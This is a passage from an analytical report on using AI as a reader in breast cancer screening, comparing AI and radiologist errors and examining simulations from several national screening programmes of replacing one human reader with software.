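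The Dutch study has the same problem. In the abstract reproduced by cancer.fr (2025), the cancers that the AI flagged and human readers missed were more often invasive or over 20 mm than the average screen-detected cancer, but only "by the time of eventual detection". These cancers matter because they became serious, but the finding doesn't show that radiologists overlook large tumours.

Fourteen radiologists looked at the 26 cancers again and rated the human-missed ones "very likely" malignant in 32% of readings, compared with 19% for the AI-missed ones. Van Winkel and colleagues infer that the original radiologists had often overlooked a suspicious area, whereas the AI had tended to score a cancer too low, sometimes only just below the operating point. This is only a plausible guess, because the 14 radiologists agreed so little with each other, especially on the human-missed cancers. If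 it is right, a lower operating point could recover some of the AI's misses without a human reader, but it would also cause more false alarms.

### Why errors coincide and why they differ

Some cancers are hard for any reader to see because they are faint or dense tissue hides them. Jiang and colleagues had two radiologists outline each cancer separately, with the pathology report available. By the article's counts, GMIC found 91% of the cancers whose outlines almost coincided and 83% of those whose outlines matched poorly. Jiang and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment on the overall texture of mammograms. A classifier that used only texture distinguished detected cancers from normal images with an area under the curve of 0.65, where 0.5 is chance. For mammograms on which readers had missed a cancer, it scored 0.53. Radiologists form a quick impression of the whole image before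 they search it, so a breast that looks normal overall may make them less alert. Jiang and colleagues hope that software will be less easily misled because it also examines small patches in detail, but they didn't test this.

Training may add to the overlap. An AI is trained on images that already have a diagnosis, and in screening most diagnoses begin with a person's suspicion. A mammogram with a cancer that nobody has diagnosed would be labelled normal in any training set that included it. Most of the cancers that Jiang and colleagues used to adapt their models were 729 Australian cases, all of which screening had eventually found. How much this matters is unclear. Before the adaptation, GMIC found 69% of the cancers that readers had once missed and 79% of the others. Afterwards it found 83% and 89%, so training on cancers that people had found narrowed the gap.

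Human lapses reduce the overlap between radiologists' errors and the AI's. A radiologist may judge the same image differently on another day, as Garland's readers did, whereas most AI systems give it the same score every time. A radiologist who skips over a corner of the breast will miss a cancer there whether or not it is hard for the AI to detect. Fatigue presumably makes such lapses more common, though these comparisons didn't measure it. Van Winkel and colleagues' readers had no time limit, so hurry isn't the only cause of lapses.

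But lapses like these don't help a human reader add to an AI. They lower the error correlation by making the person miss cancers that the AI finds, so the AI has more to add. The person can add more only if the AI gets cases wrong that people read correctly.

The most obvious reason for this is that people have more information. Radiologists can compare a mammogram with earlier ones and may know the woman's symptoms, while the AI in the Danish study had only the current images. *Comparison of Diagnostic Performance in Mammography Assessment* found that radiologists located lesions more accurately than an AI did, particularly when they had used an old mammogram or symptoms in their reading. A small patch of tissue that has grown since the last screen can worry a radiologist but get a low score from software that has no earlier image to compare. This advantage could shrink as AI systems start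 to use earlier mammograms.

### False alarms

People and AI also raise false alarms about different things. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Radiologist False Positives on Digital Breast Tomosynthesis Examinations*, from the University of California, Los Angeles, compared the two on three-dimensional mammograms from nearly 3,000 women. In a conference version of the work, each had a false-positive rate of 10%, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *Mammography Study Compares False Positives Between AI and Radiologists in DBT Screening*. Benign calcifications (small calcium deposits) accounted for 40% of the false alarms that only the AI raised, while masses accounted for 47% of those that only radiologists raised. Hall (2025), in *What a DBT Screening Study Reveals About False Positives with AI*, adds that dense breasts were a third less common among the AI-only false alarms.

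Calcifications may link these false alarms to the missed cancers. In van Winkel and colleagues' sample, radiologists described calcifications as the main finding in 27% of readings of human-missed cancers and 18% of readings of AI-missed ones. That difference could easily be due to chance. But if radiologists do dismiss calcifications more readily than AI does, they would spare many healthy women a recall but occasionally miss a cancer, and they would do the same when reviewing an AI's recalls.

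The research team suggests that findings flagged by both the AI and the radiologist may be the ones most worth acting on, according to AuntMinnie's *False-positive DBT findings differ between AI, radiologists*. That fits the English data on pairs of human readers, in which women flagged by both readers were far more likely to have cancer than women flagged by only one.

When one reader recalls far more women than the other, most of that reader's false alarms can't overlap with the other's. In the South Korean study *Screening mammography performance according to breast density*, radiologists flagged 22.4% of women without cancer and the AI flagged 7.0%. Because of this 15.4-point gap, the correlation between their errors on these women could not have exceeded 0.51. Sensitivity was similar, at 70% for radiologists and 67% for the AI, and the AI missed about 0.5 cancers per 1,000 women. If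 every flag led to a recall, adding these radiologists to the AI would have caused more than 250 false recalls for each extra cancer found, even if they had caught every cancer the AI missed. European readers recall far fewer women, so adding them would cause far fewer false recalls per extra cancer.

As in Warren and colleagues' study, some women whom the AI seemed to flag wrongly later proved to have cancer. When Kühl and colleagues also counted cancers found at the next screen or up to seven years later, the share of flagged women counted as having cancer rose from 17.5% to 21.7% for the AI and from 18.7% to 20.2% for first readers. Some of these tumours won't have existed at the time of the mammogram.

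## Errors shared among AI readers, and what carries over from human pairs

A radiologist who misses the same cancers as an AI adds little to it, so a service might get its second opinion from software instead, either by running the same system twice or by buying another from a different maker. If every site in a programme uses one system, all the women screened are exposed to the same errors.

### The same software reading twice

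Most screening software gives an image the same score every time it reads it, so a second reading adds no information, even at a different threshold. Brancato, Magni and colleagues (2025), in *AI-supported approaches for mammography single and double reading*, ran Lunit's AI on 150 Italian mammograms, 30 of them with cancer. The AI found 25 of the cancers at an operating point of 10% and 23 at 20%. Both readings use the same score, so the 23 must be among the 25, and acting on either reading would still find only 25. Multiplying the two miss rates would give 4% as the share of cancers missed by both readings, but the true figure is 17%.

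A radiologist's second look is more useful, since Garland's readers contradicted themselves about a fifth of the time. General-purpose chat models are more like people in this respect because their answers can change from run to run. *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) tested five such models on 50 difficult X-rays, CT scans and MRI scans, three times each. Reliability from run to run was substantial for GPT-5 and o3, moderate for Grok-4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and "poor" for Claude Opus 4.1.

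Opus scored 1%, so at most four of its 150 answers can have earned any credit, and its runs agreed almost perfectly in being wrong. Reliability statistics can be very low when results vary so little, as kappa can be when disease is rare, so the "poor" rating doesn't mean that another run would have corrected many errors. Rerunning a model and taking the majority answer also helps only where the model is usually right. On a yes-or-no question, a majority of three independent runs raises a 70% chance of a correct answer to 78%, but lowers a 30% chance to 22%.

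### Two systems from different makers

Systems developed separately can still make the same errors, as Knight and Leveson's 27 programs showed. AI systems from two makers read the same faint or hidden cancers, and they may have been trained on similar labels. *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* (Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma, 2026) discusses an argument by Grote and Berens that a clinician could reasonably defer to an AI because its developers probably trained and validated it on the opinions of several experts. But training on expert opinions is also a reason to expect overlapping errors, since similar labels can pass the experts' oversights on to both systems.

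Jiang and colleagues tested two research models. Each model's detection rate was about 7 percentage points lower for cancers that radiologists had missed one screening round earlier than for other cancers. The models therefore seem to share some difficulties with each other and with radiologists. But their separate detection rates don't show whether they missed cancers in the same women.

Accuracy figures alone aren't enough to determine how much a second AI system would add, because they don't show how many errors the two systems share. In *Studying human-AI collaboration protocols*, Cabitza, Campagner and Sconfienza (2021) trained two image-recognition networks on the same 702 knee MRI cases and tested them on another 427. One network made 78 errors (81.7% accuracy) and the other made 66 (84.5%). They would share about 12 errors if they failed independently, but the totals allow any number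 from 0 to 66. The study used one network as a partner for radiologists and the other as a benchmark to beat, so it didn't measure how well the two would perform together.

Two very inaccurate systems will still get many cases wrong between them, however different their errors. In Datta and colleagues' test, the best two models scored 30% and 29%. Even if they had never earned credit on the same case, someone who always knew which one to believe would have scored 59%, compared with 83% for the radiologists. The researchers chose hard cases, and newer models have since replaced the ones tested, so these scores don't show how well current systems or screening software perform.

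### What written cases show about error diversity

The clearest evidence that people and models make different errors comes from written cases. Zöller and colleagues (2025) compared diagnoses by doctors and language models on 2,133 case descriptions and found that human errors differed more from model errors than the models' errors differed from one another. ICT&health's *Collaboration between humans and AI improves the diagnostic process* reports that groups of models outperformed 85% of the human diagnosticians on average, yet people often got the diagnosis right when the AI failed. Adding one model to a group of people, or one person to a group of models, improved the result. Groups with several people and several models were the most reliable.

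If the same held for mammograms, a service with one AI would gain more from adding a radiologist than from adding an equally accurate second AI. But Science of Intelligence's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* notes that these diagnoses were open-ended. Combining opinions works differently when there are many possible answers. Two doctors who are both wrong about a rare illness will often name different diseases, so agreement between them strongly suggests they are right. Agreement is weaker evidence on mammograms, because two readers who both miss a cancer will both answer "normal".

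Suppose three readers are each independently right on 40% of some difficult cases. If no two of them ever give the same wrong answer, the most popular answer, with ties settled at random, is right about 50% of the time. If the only possible answers are yes and no, the majority is right only 35% of the time. The text study supports the idea that people and models bring different knowledge to a case, but the size of its gains is a poor guide to how many cancers a mixed pair would find.

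### One system at every site

Even when an AI and a radiologist have the same average miss rate, their errors are distributed differently across a programme. In an invented example, a programme has 1,000 cancers a year, 40 of them of an unusual type, and 50 radiologists share the reading equally. Each radiologist has a one-in-five chance of a blind spot that makes them miss every cancer of this type. With one radiologist reading each image, the programme misses about 8 of the 40, usually between 2 and 15. If a single AI with the same chance of a blind spot reads every image instead, the programme still misses 8 on average, but the actual number is either 0 or 40.

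The same thing happens with two readers. On average, two radiologists with independent blind spots together miss 1.6 of the 40 cancers. A radiologist and the AI together also miss 1.6 on average, but they miss about 8 if the AI has the blind spot. Every site using the AI then effectively has only one reader for that type of cancer.

This problem gets worse over repeated screens. A woman whose cancer one radiologist misses will probably have a different reader at her next screen, who has a four-in-five chance of not sharing the blind spot. Unchanged software would miss the cancer again unless the cancer had grown or changed enough to raise the score.

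This averaging works only for faults that are particular to individual readers. If a national training course taught every radiologist to dismiss the same sign, that error would also repeat across the programme. A single correction can fix a fault in one AI everywhere, but the fault can be hard to notice. At the two London services described earlier, it was obvious within weeks that the AI was flagging too many cases. If a fault instead lowered the scores of some cancers, recalls would fall, which would look like an improvement until interval cancers began to appear. Using different systems at different sites would limit the damage and let the programme compare their results, though it wouldn't reduce the average number of misses.

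Sharing an AI also makes results more uniform, which is partly a benefit. In *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for screening mammography*, agreement between reader pairs about whom to recall rose from a kappa of 0.65 under routine double reading to 0.74 with the AI as second reader. Sensitivity rose by 7.6 percentage points and specificity fell by 3.4. In Brancato and colleagues' test, the sensitivity of pairs of radiologists ranged from 60% to 100%, while that of pairs of one radiologist and the AI ranged from 86.7% to 100%. A woman's result therefore depended less on which radiologist read her images. But every cancer that a mixed pair missed was among the five the AI had missed.

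### The same radiologists with a person or an AI

The argument for replacing one of two radiologists with an AI often starts from human double reading, in which two people find more cancers than one because they make different mistakes. An AI works differently from a person, so its mistakes should differ even more, and a mixed pair should do better than two people. A mixed pair could do better even if this reasoning is wrong, because the AI might be more accurate than the radiologist it replaces.

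In Brancato and colleagues' study, 26 radiologists, four of them trainees, separately read the same 150 mammograms without earlier images or clinical histories. The researchers formed all 325 possible pairs of radiologists and also paired each radiologist with the AI at its 10% threshold. A breast counted as flagged if either reader flagged it, with no arbiter. The radiologist-AI pairs found 91.8% of cancers and the human pairs 87.4%, with similar specificity (83.0% and 84.0%).

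The AI alone found 83.3% of the cancers, while the average radiologist found 69.2%. This is enough to compare how far the errors overlapped.

| Pair | Both miss | Expected if errors were independent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 12.6% | 9.4% | 3.2 points |
| Radiologist and AI | 8.2% | 5.1% | 3.1 points |

The AI's errors correlated with the radiologists' errors about as much as the radiologists' errors correlated with each other, at a little under 0.2 in both cases. A human partner as accurate as the AI, with the usual human overlap, would have brought the pair's sensitivity to about 92%, practically the same as the AI did. In this test, the AI's accuracy explains its advantage, and there is no sign of an extra gain from making different kinds of mistakes.

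With only 30 cancers, this result is far from conclusive. The difference between 91.8% and 87.4% is 1.3 cancers, and the estimate of what radiologists add to the AI is based on five cancers. The reported p-value of 0.016 was calculated as if the 325 human pairs were independent, but they are combinations of the same 26 people reading the same 30 cancers. The overlap is also much lower than in the Danish screening data, where the correlation was about 0.5. This is probably because the test included few or no cancers that everyone had missed at screening.

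Cabitza and colleagues cite an earlier comparison in which one radiologist and the best of several algorithms together identified more cases than two radiologists did. Accuracy may also explain this result, because choosing the best algorithm gave that pair an accuracy advantage.

Their own knee MRI study shows that a less accurate AI can still be part of a good team. Twelve radiologists looked for ligament and meniscus tears in the 427 test cases. The researchers dropped the most and least accurate radiologists, leaving ten who averaged 80.8% accuracy. In each simulated team, one radiologist read first, the weaker network read second, and another radiologist voted if they disagreed. These teams were significantly more accurate than the stronger network, although that network alone was more accurate than each of the ten radiologists.

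This is good evidence for voting, but it doesn't show how much the machine contributed, because the main tests didn't compare these teams with teams of three radiologists. Cabitza and colleagues also found that going from one reader to three gave the largest gain and that going beyond five added little. Most of the improvement could therefore come from having three similarly accurate readers, whether human or machine.

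The study also overstates how much voting reduces errors. Cabitza and colleagues write that, with independent readers, the error rate of a vote scales roughly as the cube of one reader's error rate. But a vote of three is wrong whenever at least two readers are wrong. By the earlier formula for a majority of three, if each reader is wrong 19% of the time, close to these radiologists' rate, the vote would be wrong 9.5% of the time, not the 0.7% that cubing gives. The analysis also counts 90 teams when only 45 are distinct, because swapping the first radiologist with the one who breaks ties never changes a simple majority. Counting each team twice makes the statistical tests look stronger than they should.

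Even results from a direct comparison of human and mixed pairs may not hold for another group of readers. In the eye study by Baek and colleagues, the mixed pairs' results on macular degeneration depended on which specialists took part.

### Which conditions carry over

Human pairs did well when they read independently, were similarly accurate, made errors that varied between people and from day to day, and had an arbiter who treated both opinions alike.

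A mixed pair meets the independence condition only if the radiologist doesn't copy the AI, and copying may become more common over time. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists through more than 100,000 scans as a hospital system introduced an AI for detecting blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the AI flagged at first, and 12% by the second year. They may have learned that the AI was usually right, or they may have stopped checking it as carefully, and we can't tell which from the rejection rate alone. Disagreement rates measured in an AI's first months can therefore go out of date quickly.

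Readers can also misjudge how independent the AI is. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which professional radiologists gave too little weight to the AI's predictions and treated them as statistically independent of their own information. Access to the predictions didn't improve the radiologists' performance on average.

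In the earlier invented example, the AI misses 20% of cancers and the radiologist misses 25%. If their errors are independent, about one in 3,000 women cleared by both has cancer. If the correlation is 0.4 between their misses and 0.2 between their false alarms, the figure is about one in 1,270. In that case, a radiologist who treats the AI's agreement as independent confirmation would underestimate the chance that a woman cleared by both has cancer by more than half.

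Whether an AI and a radiologist have similar accuracy depends on the radiologist. Brancato and colleagues emphasise that the AI helps weaker readers most. This is true of the improvement over the radiologist alone, but the improvement over the AI alone is largest with stronger readers.

| Radiologists | Sensitivity alone | Sensitivity with AI as second reader | Share of the AI's misses they catch | Share of cancers flagged by only one reader that arbitration must keep |
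|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less sensitive half | 56.7% | 89.5% | 37% | 84% |
| All 26 | 69.2% | 91.8% | 51% | 73% |
| More sensitive half | 81.8% | 94.1% | 65% | 53% |

The AI raises detection by 32.8 percentage points among the less sensitive half of radiologists and by 12.3 among the more sensitive half. But the less sensitive half adds 6 points to the AI's own sensitivity, while the more sensitive half adds 11. If a service has already decided to have an AI read everything, it has more reason to use its best radiologists alongside the software.

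The last column shows the share of disputed cancers that arbiters must get right for the pair to find as many cancers as the AI alone, assuming that share is the same for both readers' findings. For two equally accurate people, it is 50%. When this AI is paired with a radiologist, it is close to 50% for the more sensitive radiologists but 84% for the less sensitive ones. A service that replaces one of two average radiologists with a more accurate AI therefore needs better arbitration than before for the remaining radiologist to add any detections to the AI's.

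**Variation in errors** carries over only in part. Radiologists still differ from each other and from one day to the next, but in a mixed pair this variation mostly produces errors that the AI can correct. Copies of one AI all make the same errors, so adding more of them corrects nothing. Two different AI systems differ in design, but neither varies from day to day, and a cancer that both consistently miss will be missed at every site that uses the pair.

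The final condition is an **arbiter who treats both opinions alike**. Brancato and colleagues didn't test it because nobody in their study could overrule a flag. Cabitza and colleagues met it artificially, since their third reader didn't know there had been a disagreement or which opinion came from software. An arbiter in a screening service usually knows both, and in Warren and colleagues' study arbiters dismissed many of the cancers the AI had flagged.

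If two AI systems do all the first reads, the arbiter may be the only person involved. Pozzi and colleagues discuss a "rule of disagreement" proposed by Kempt and Nagel, under which a second physician gives an opinion when the AI and the first physician differ. If a similar rule were applied to two AI systems, people would see only the disputed cases, and nobody would look at a cancer that both systems had missed. That is a good reason to measure how often two products miss the same cancers before letting them clear women together.

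### Complementarity as evidence of reliability

Research on human-AI teams often sets a stricter standard than beating the human-only service. A team shows complementarity if its error is lower than that of either member alone. With $L$ for the average cost of errors, the condition is:

$$L_{\text{team}} < \min(L_{\text{human}}, L_{\text{AI}})$$

In *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) argue that whether a person and an AI do better together than either does alone is a poor measure of performance. A service can apply it only after learning the right answers, so a radiologist can't use it to decide whom to believe about the current image. It also doesn't account for the size of the gain, the work needed to get it or whether some groups of patients are worse off. An unskilled person and a bad AI can meet the standard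 by doing slightly better together, even if their combined performance is still poor.

In Brancato and colleagues' results, the pairs without an arbiter found about 2.5 more of the 30 cancers than the AI alone but wrongly flagged about 17 more of the 270 healthy breasts. They show complementarity if missing a cancer counts as at least seven times as bad as a false flag. In a screening population where 60 women in 10,000 have cancer, the same rates would mean more than 120 false flags per extra cancer found. So the same readers, reading equally well, could show complementarity in the test set but not in practice.

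Complementarity, where a human-AI team outperforms both the person and the AI, is also less common than the idea of different errors might suggest. Ferrario and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of more than 100 studies in which teams often beat people alone but, on average, did not beat the better of the person and the AI. On prediction tasks, the teams did significantly worse than the better member.

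They propose treating a record of complementarity as evidence that a human-AI process is reliable. On this view, a patient or regulator who can't check a diagnosis may still have good reason to accept it if the process that produced it usually gets such cases right. Past complementarity is evidence that it does, alongside other evidence such as validation on the right population, monitoring and control over software updates. Complementarity isn't necessary for reliability, because nobody can improve on a perfect AI, and it isn't sufficient, because a team can outperform both of its members and still be unreliable.

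This is a sensible way for a patient or regulator to use the evidence, but a service deciding whether to pay for a second reader still needs to know how much the reader changes the numbers of cancers detected and false recalls. The record may also be out of date. If radiologists come to reject 12% of an AI's positive findings instead of 30%, the team has changed even if the software and the official procedure haven't. Ferrario and colleagues accept that the evidence is strongest when the gains last over time and through updates.

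A human reader can also be worth having when past evaluations show no complementarity. In the earlier example of a programme with 40 unusual cancers, the AI has no blind spot in most years. The radiologists then add nothing on these cancers, and a few wrong vetoes may even leave the pair slightly worse than the AI alone. In a year when an update gives the AI a blind spot, the same radiologists flag about 32 of the 40. A programme that evaluated the pair only in ordinary years would find no complementarity and might drop the human read before such a fault occurred. The value of that protection depends on how often such faults occur and whether monitoring would catch them sooner, and neither can be estimated from a normal year's accuracy figures.

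## Simulations on past screening records

Most evaluations of AI in breast screening use past records, according to *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*. Screening services keep the images and both readers' opinions, and after a few years they also have a list of the women who turned out to have cancer. Researchers can use these records to estimate what would have happened if an AI had taken one reader's place. These simulations can be very large and don't affect anyone's care, but the records lack some of the decisions the new arrangement would have required.

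A simulation usually has five steps:

1. Researchers run one version of the AI on the stored images and use an operating point to turn each score into "recall" or "normal".
2. They drop one reader's recorded opinion and put the AI's in its place.
3. If the AI and the remaining reader agree, their shared opinion usually becomes the result.
4. If the two disagree, the researchers use the arbiter's recorded decision, or assume one if there is no record.
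5. They compare the results with the known cancers and count cancers found, false recalls and human reads.

The fourth step causes the most trouble because services that arbitrate only disagreements have no recorded decision for women whom both readers cleared but the AI flags. Every cancer that both readers missed and the AI might catch is in this group.

### Filling in the missing arbitration

One early large simulation used a rule that nearly always went against the AI in these cases. Sharma, Ng and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading*, paired an AI called Mia with the first reader on 275,900 examinations from Britain and Hungary. When the two disagreed and the records contained no arbitration, the researchers used the opinion of the second reader, whom the AI was replacing. The second reader had agreed with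 the first in those cases, so the AI's opinion was always overruled.

The AI flagged 111 of the 373 interval cancers, but the simulated pair recalled only 27 of them. Sharma and colleagues concluded that the AI could replace the second reader with no more than a small loss on any measure. The loss was almost bound to be small, because the AI could seldom change a result on which the two human readers had agreed. Sharma and colleagues describe the pair's cancer detection figures as a lower bound. The estimate that arbitration would rise from 3.3% to 12.3% of examinations is more informative, since it doesn't depend on what the arbiter decides.

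Frazer, Peña-Solorzano and colleagues, in *Comparison of AI-integrated pathways with human-AI interaction in population mammographic screening*, object to reusing the replaced reader as arbiter because readers tend to miss the same hard cancers. Their simulation of 149,105 Australian examinations used an artificial arbiter instead. It looked up whether each woman had cancer, then gave the right answer with a probability of 97.5% if she did and 56.3% if she didn't. These were the rates at which the programme's real arbiters had recalled women with cancer and cleared women without it, among those who reached them.

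The simulated arbiter may be unrealistically accurate. The 97.5% comes from women on whom two human readers had disagreed, so at least one had seen something suspicious. The simulation applies the same rate to women whom only the AI flagged, including those whom both original readers had cleared. By Frazer and colleagues' own argument, cancers in these women should also be harder for an arbiter to detect.

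The published totals are enough to work out how much depends on this assumption. Of 1,329 cancers, the AI by itself found 75.0% and the average reader 66.3%, while the AI, one reader and the simulated arbiter together found 1,094. These figures imply roughly the following split: both the AI and the reader flagged 776 cancers, only the AI flagged 221, only the reader flagged 105, and neither flagged 227.

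With the simulated arbiter, the human-AI pair finds 33 more cancers than the 1,061 found by two people with arbitration. If the arbiter recalled only 83% of the cancers that the AI alone had flagged, that advantage would disappear. If the arbiter recalled 54% of them, the pair would find 997 cancers, the same as the AI with no human reader. All three cases use the same images, AI and first reads.

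Frazer and colleagues tested what would happen if the AI swayed the arbiter. Sensitivity stayed above that of two human readers until the arbiter deferred to the AI in roughly 30% of their disagreements. But they didn't test an arbiter who distrusts the AI, which is the more relevant risk here, given the cancers that arbiters dismissed in Warren and colleagues' study.

Past consensus meetings also dismissed suspicious cases that turned out to be cancer. *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations* includes 60 Norwegian women with interval cancers whom one radiologist had rated "probably benign" and the other negative. The AI ranked all 60 women's examinations among the most suspicious 3%, but the programme had recalled only eight of the women. Interval cancers are by definition cancers that screening missed, so this sample exaggerates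 how often arbiters dismiss cancer. Even so, an arbiter who is right 97.5% of the time would rarely make such mistakes.

### The five-service NHS study

Kelly and colleagues ran Google's AI on the mammograms of 115,973 women from five English screening services, most of whom had attended in 2015 or 2016. Google took part in the research. Over 39 months of follow-up, 2,001 of the women were diagnosed with cancer: 876 at the original screen, 336 between screens and 789 at the next screen.

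The AI found 54.1% of these cancers and first readers found 43.7%. It correctly cleared 94.3% of women without cancer, compared with 95.2% for first readers. Per 10,000 women, acting on the AI's assessments would have found 18 more cancers and recalled about 100 more women.

About a quarter of the AI's detections were cancers that the services had not found at that screen. Among these, the AI marked the exact lesion in only 58.1% of the interval cancers and 53.1% of the cancers found at the next screen. Excluding the cancers it did not mark exactly reduces the AI's total from about 1,080 to about 950, still above the first readers' 874. This comparison is stricter on the AI than on the first readers, whose marks are not on record and so can't be checked the same way.

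The AI did best with women attending for the first time. It found the most cancers and recalled 7.1% of these women, while first readers flagged 11.8% and the services recalled 8.5% after arbitration. At later screens, it again found the most cancers but also flagged the most women. Frazer and colleagues also found that their AI alone outperformed two readers with arbitration at first screens. Neither AI used earlier mammograms, which human readers can consult at later screens, so a human reader may have less to add at a woman's first screen.

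The study then simulated replacing the second reader with the AI. Human reads before arbitration fell by 46.4%, from 249,916 to 133,943. The fall was less than half because about 9,000 women whose images the AI couldn't process kept two human readers. Arbitration reads rose by 60.3%, from 7,740 to 12,408. Kelly and colleagues counted each arbitration as five ordinary reads, based on earlier timings of 132 seconds for an arbitration and 25 seconds for an ordinary read. On that basis, total reading work fell by 32.1%.

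The AI and one person flagged 231 cancers that two people had missed, and missed 40 that two people had flagged. Invasive or high-grade cancers made up 215 of the 231 and 35 of the 40. Kelly and colleagues report this as a rise of 17.7% or 20.2% in cancer detection, depending on whether a service arbitrates every recall or only disagreements. Both percentages count cancers that would have reached arbitration or the assessment clinic. The records couldn't show how many of the 231 an arbiter would have recalled.

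Replacing one reader with AI still looks fairly safe on these figures. If arbiters treated all other cancers as before, they could dismiss four-fifths of the 231 cancers and one reader plus AI would still match two human readers. In practice, arbiters might also dismiss some cancers that both human readers had flagged, because the AI's disagreement would now send those cases to arbitration.

It is much less certain whether the remaining reader improves on the AI. The AI alone found 93 cancers per 10,000 women, and the AI and one person together flagged about 102, so the person adds at most about 9 per 10,000 before arbitration removes any. These rates imply that, in total, roughly 100 cancers were flagged only by the person and roughly 310 only by the AI. If arbiters keep the same share of each group, they have to keep more than three-quarters of these disputed cancers for the pair to find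 more than the AI alone.

The study doesn't include a similar estimate for false recalls. The AI alone would have recalled 6.5% of women, while the services actually recalled 4.0%, so human review could spare many women a clinic visit. How many it would spare depends on the same missing arbitration decisions.

### The live feasibility phase

Kelly and colleagues also ran the AI alongside routine reading at 12 London sites, without letting it influence anyone's care. It read 9,266 eligible cases over about eight weeks. The AI's result typically arrived 18 minutes after the screen, while the first human read took about two days. Only 73 women had cancers found within the three months of follow-up, too few for a useful comparison of accuracy.

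This phase tested an assumption behind the workload estimates. The simulation's thresholds suited older images and flagged too many women in the live run. The team wanted the AI's recall rate to be no more than two percentage points above the first readers'. After they raised the threshold, the AI narrowly met that target at one service, but at the other it still flagged about twice as many women as the first readers did, which would mean far more arbitration.

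The older records already showed that the AI's flagging rate differed between models from the same manufacturer. It flagged 10.9% of women imaged on a newer model and 6.3% of those imaged on an older one. The average from a simulation can therefore be falsely reassuring if most of the images come from machines that the service is about to retire.

There were also practical obstacles that no simulation would reveal. The national screening software couldn't accept an AI's opinion automatically, and it required a reason for each recall, which the AI doesn't give. Eight of the nine services the team interviewed still used paper to track which reads remained.

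### Replacing the first or the second reader

Simulations often treat the two human readers as interchangeable. Elhakim, Stougaard and colleagues (2024), in *AI-integrated Screening to Replace Double Reading of Mammograms*, tested this assumption on the same 249,402 Danish examinations that Kühl and colleagues used. They compared ordinary double reading with three arrangements that each roughly halved the number of human reads. Where an arbitration was missing, they simulated one with the original arbiters' accuracy.

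| Arrangement | Cancers found per 1,000 | Change in sensitivity | Change in arbitration rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two readers with arbitration | 6.03 | – | – |
| AI replaces the first reader | 6.09 | No clear change | +0.99 points |
| AI replaces the second reader | 5.91 | −1.58 points | +1.22 points |
| AI decides the highest and lowest scores, two readers the rest | 6.14 | +1.33 points | −0.88 points |

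Both replacement arrangements used the same AI and threshold, so the difference in results came from the human readers. Second readers in this region were more experienced than first readers and did better on every measure. Replacing them left the AI paired with the weaker reader, and about 32 fewer cancers were detected.

In the same records, Kühl and colleagues found that the AI alone detected 1,273 cancers at the threshold used in these arrangements. Adding a first reader and arbitration raises this to about 1,474, while adding a second reader and arbitration instead raises it to about 1,519. The second readers, who are more experienced, therefore add about 246 cancers, and the first readers add about 201. Kühl and colleagues' overlap figures, which are for a slightly different threshold, imply that the simulated arbiter recalled about nine in ten of the disputed cancers. If real arbiters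 recalled fewer, both groups would add less.

In the third arrangement, the AI cleared women with very low scores and recalled those with very high ones, and two people read the images of the middle half. This found about 27 more cancers than ordinary double reading. All three arrangements found fewer of the cancers that people had caught at screening and more of the interval cancers. The third arrangement probably did better because nobody could overrule the AI's recalls and two people still read the middle half.

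The comparison may somewhat favor sorting, because Elhakim and colleagues chose its two thresholds on the same examinations they used to test it, aiming to match the original recall rate. They also note that Danish guidelines don't allow an AI to replace both readers.

### What the human readers add in each simulation

Each of these studies reports how the AI performed alone or gives enough figures to calculate it. The table compares the AI alone with the same AI plus human readers, per 10,000 examinations. The Norwegian study did not combine the AI with human readers, so its rows count a cancer as found if the AI flagged it or the original programme detected it.

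| Arrangement | Cancers found by AI alone | Found with human readers | Difference | Treatment of disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark, first reader added | 51.0 | 59.1 | 8.1 | Simulated arbiter |
| Denmark, second reader added | 51.0 | 60.9 | 9.9 | Simulated arbiter |
| Australia, one reader added | 66.9 | 73.4 | 6.5 | Simulated arbiter |
| England, one reader added | 93.3 | About 102 | About 9 | Every flagged cancer counts |
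| Britain and Hungary, one reader added | 77.9 | About 83 | About 5 | Past arbiter or replaced reader |
| Norway, two readers added, AI flags 3% | 51.3 | 62.1 | 10.9 | Every flagged cancer counts |
| Norway, two readers added, AI flags 10% | 61.3 | 65.6 | 4.2 | Every flagged cancer counts |

The rows can't be used to rank AI systems, because the studies differ in follow-up, cancer rates and thresholds. The last column matters more. Counting every flagged cancer gives the most that human readers could add. A simulated arbiter gives a slightly lower figure, which is still too high if real arbiters dismiss more of the AI's findings than the simulated one does. Sharma and colleagues' rule discards cancers that the AI had already found, so it may understate the human contribution.

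The Norwegian rows describe two readers, but a smaller Norwegian study, *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway*, helps to estimate what one reader would add. Its AI gave 69 of the cancers found at screening a score below the top band. Both radiologists had flagged 48 of these and only one had flagged the other 21, so a single reader chosen at random would have flagged about 58 of the 69, or 85%.

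The AI's operating point changes how much people add as much as the choice of country does. When the Norwegian AI flags 10% of examinations instead of 3%, it finds many of the cancers that people would otherwise have added, so the number they add falls from 10.9 to 4.2 per 10,000. But the AI also flags about 71,000 more examinations, nearly all from women without cancer, so people become more useful for cancelling recalls.

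Sharma and colleagues found the same contrast between countries. At the British sites, the AI alone wrongly flagged about 10% of healthy women, and adding a human reader and arbitration cut this to about 3%. In Hungary, the AI alone wrongly flagged 3.9%, and the pair wrongly recalled slightly more, 4.2%. Some of the British benefit comes from testing the AI alone at a threshold chosen for use with human readers.

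In the Australian study, the AI alone performed about as well as the average reader on false recalls. Adding a reader and the simulated arbiter prevented about 27 false recalls and found 6.5 more cancers per 10,000 examinations. This is the clearest case among the simulations of people improving both results, though the gain in cancer detection depends on the generous assumption about the arbiter.

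### Sending people only the uncertain cases

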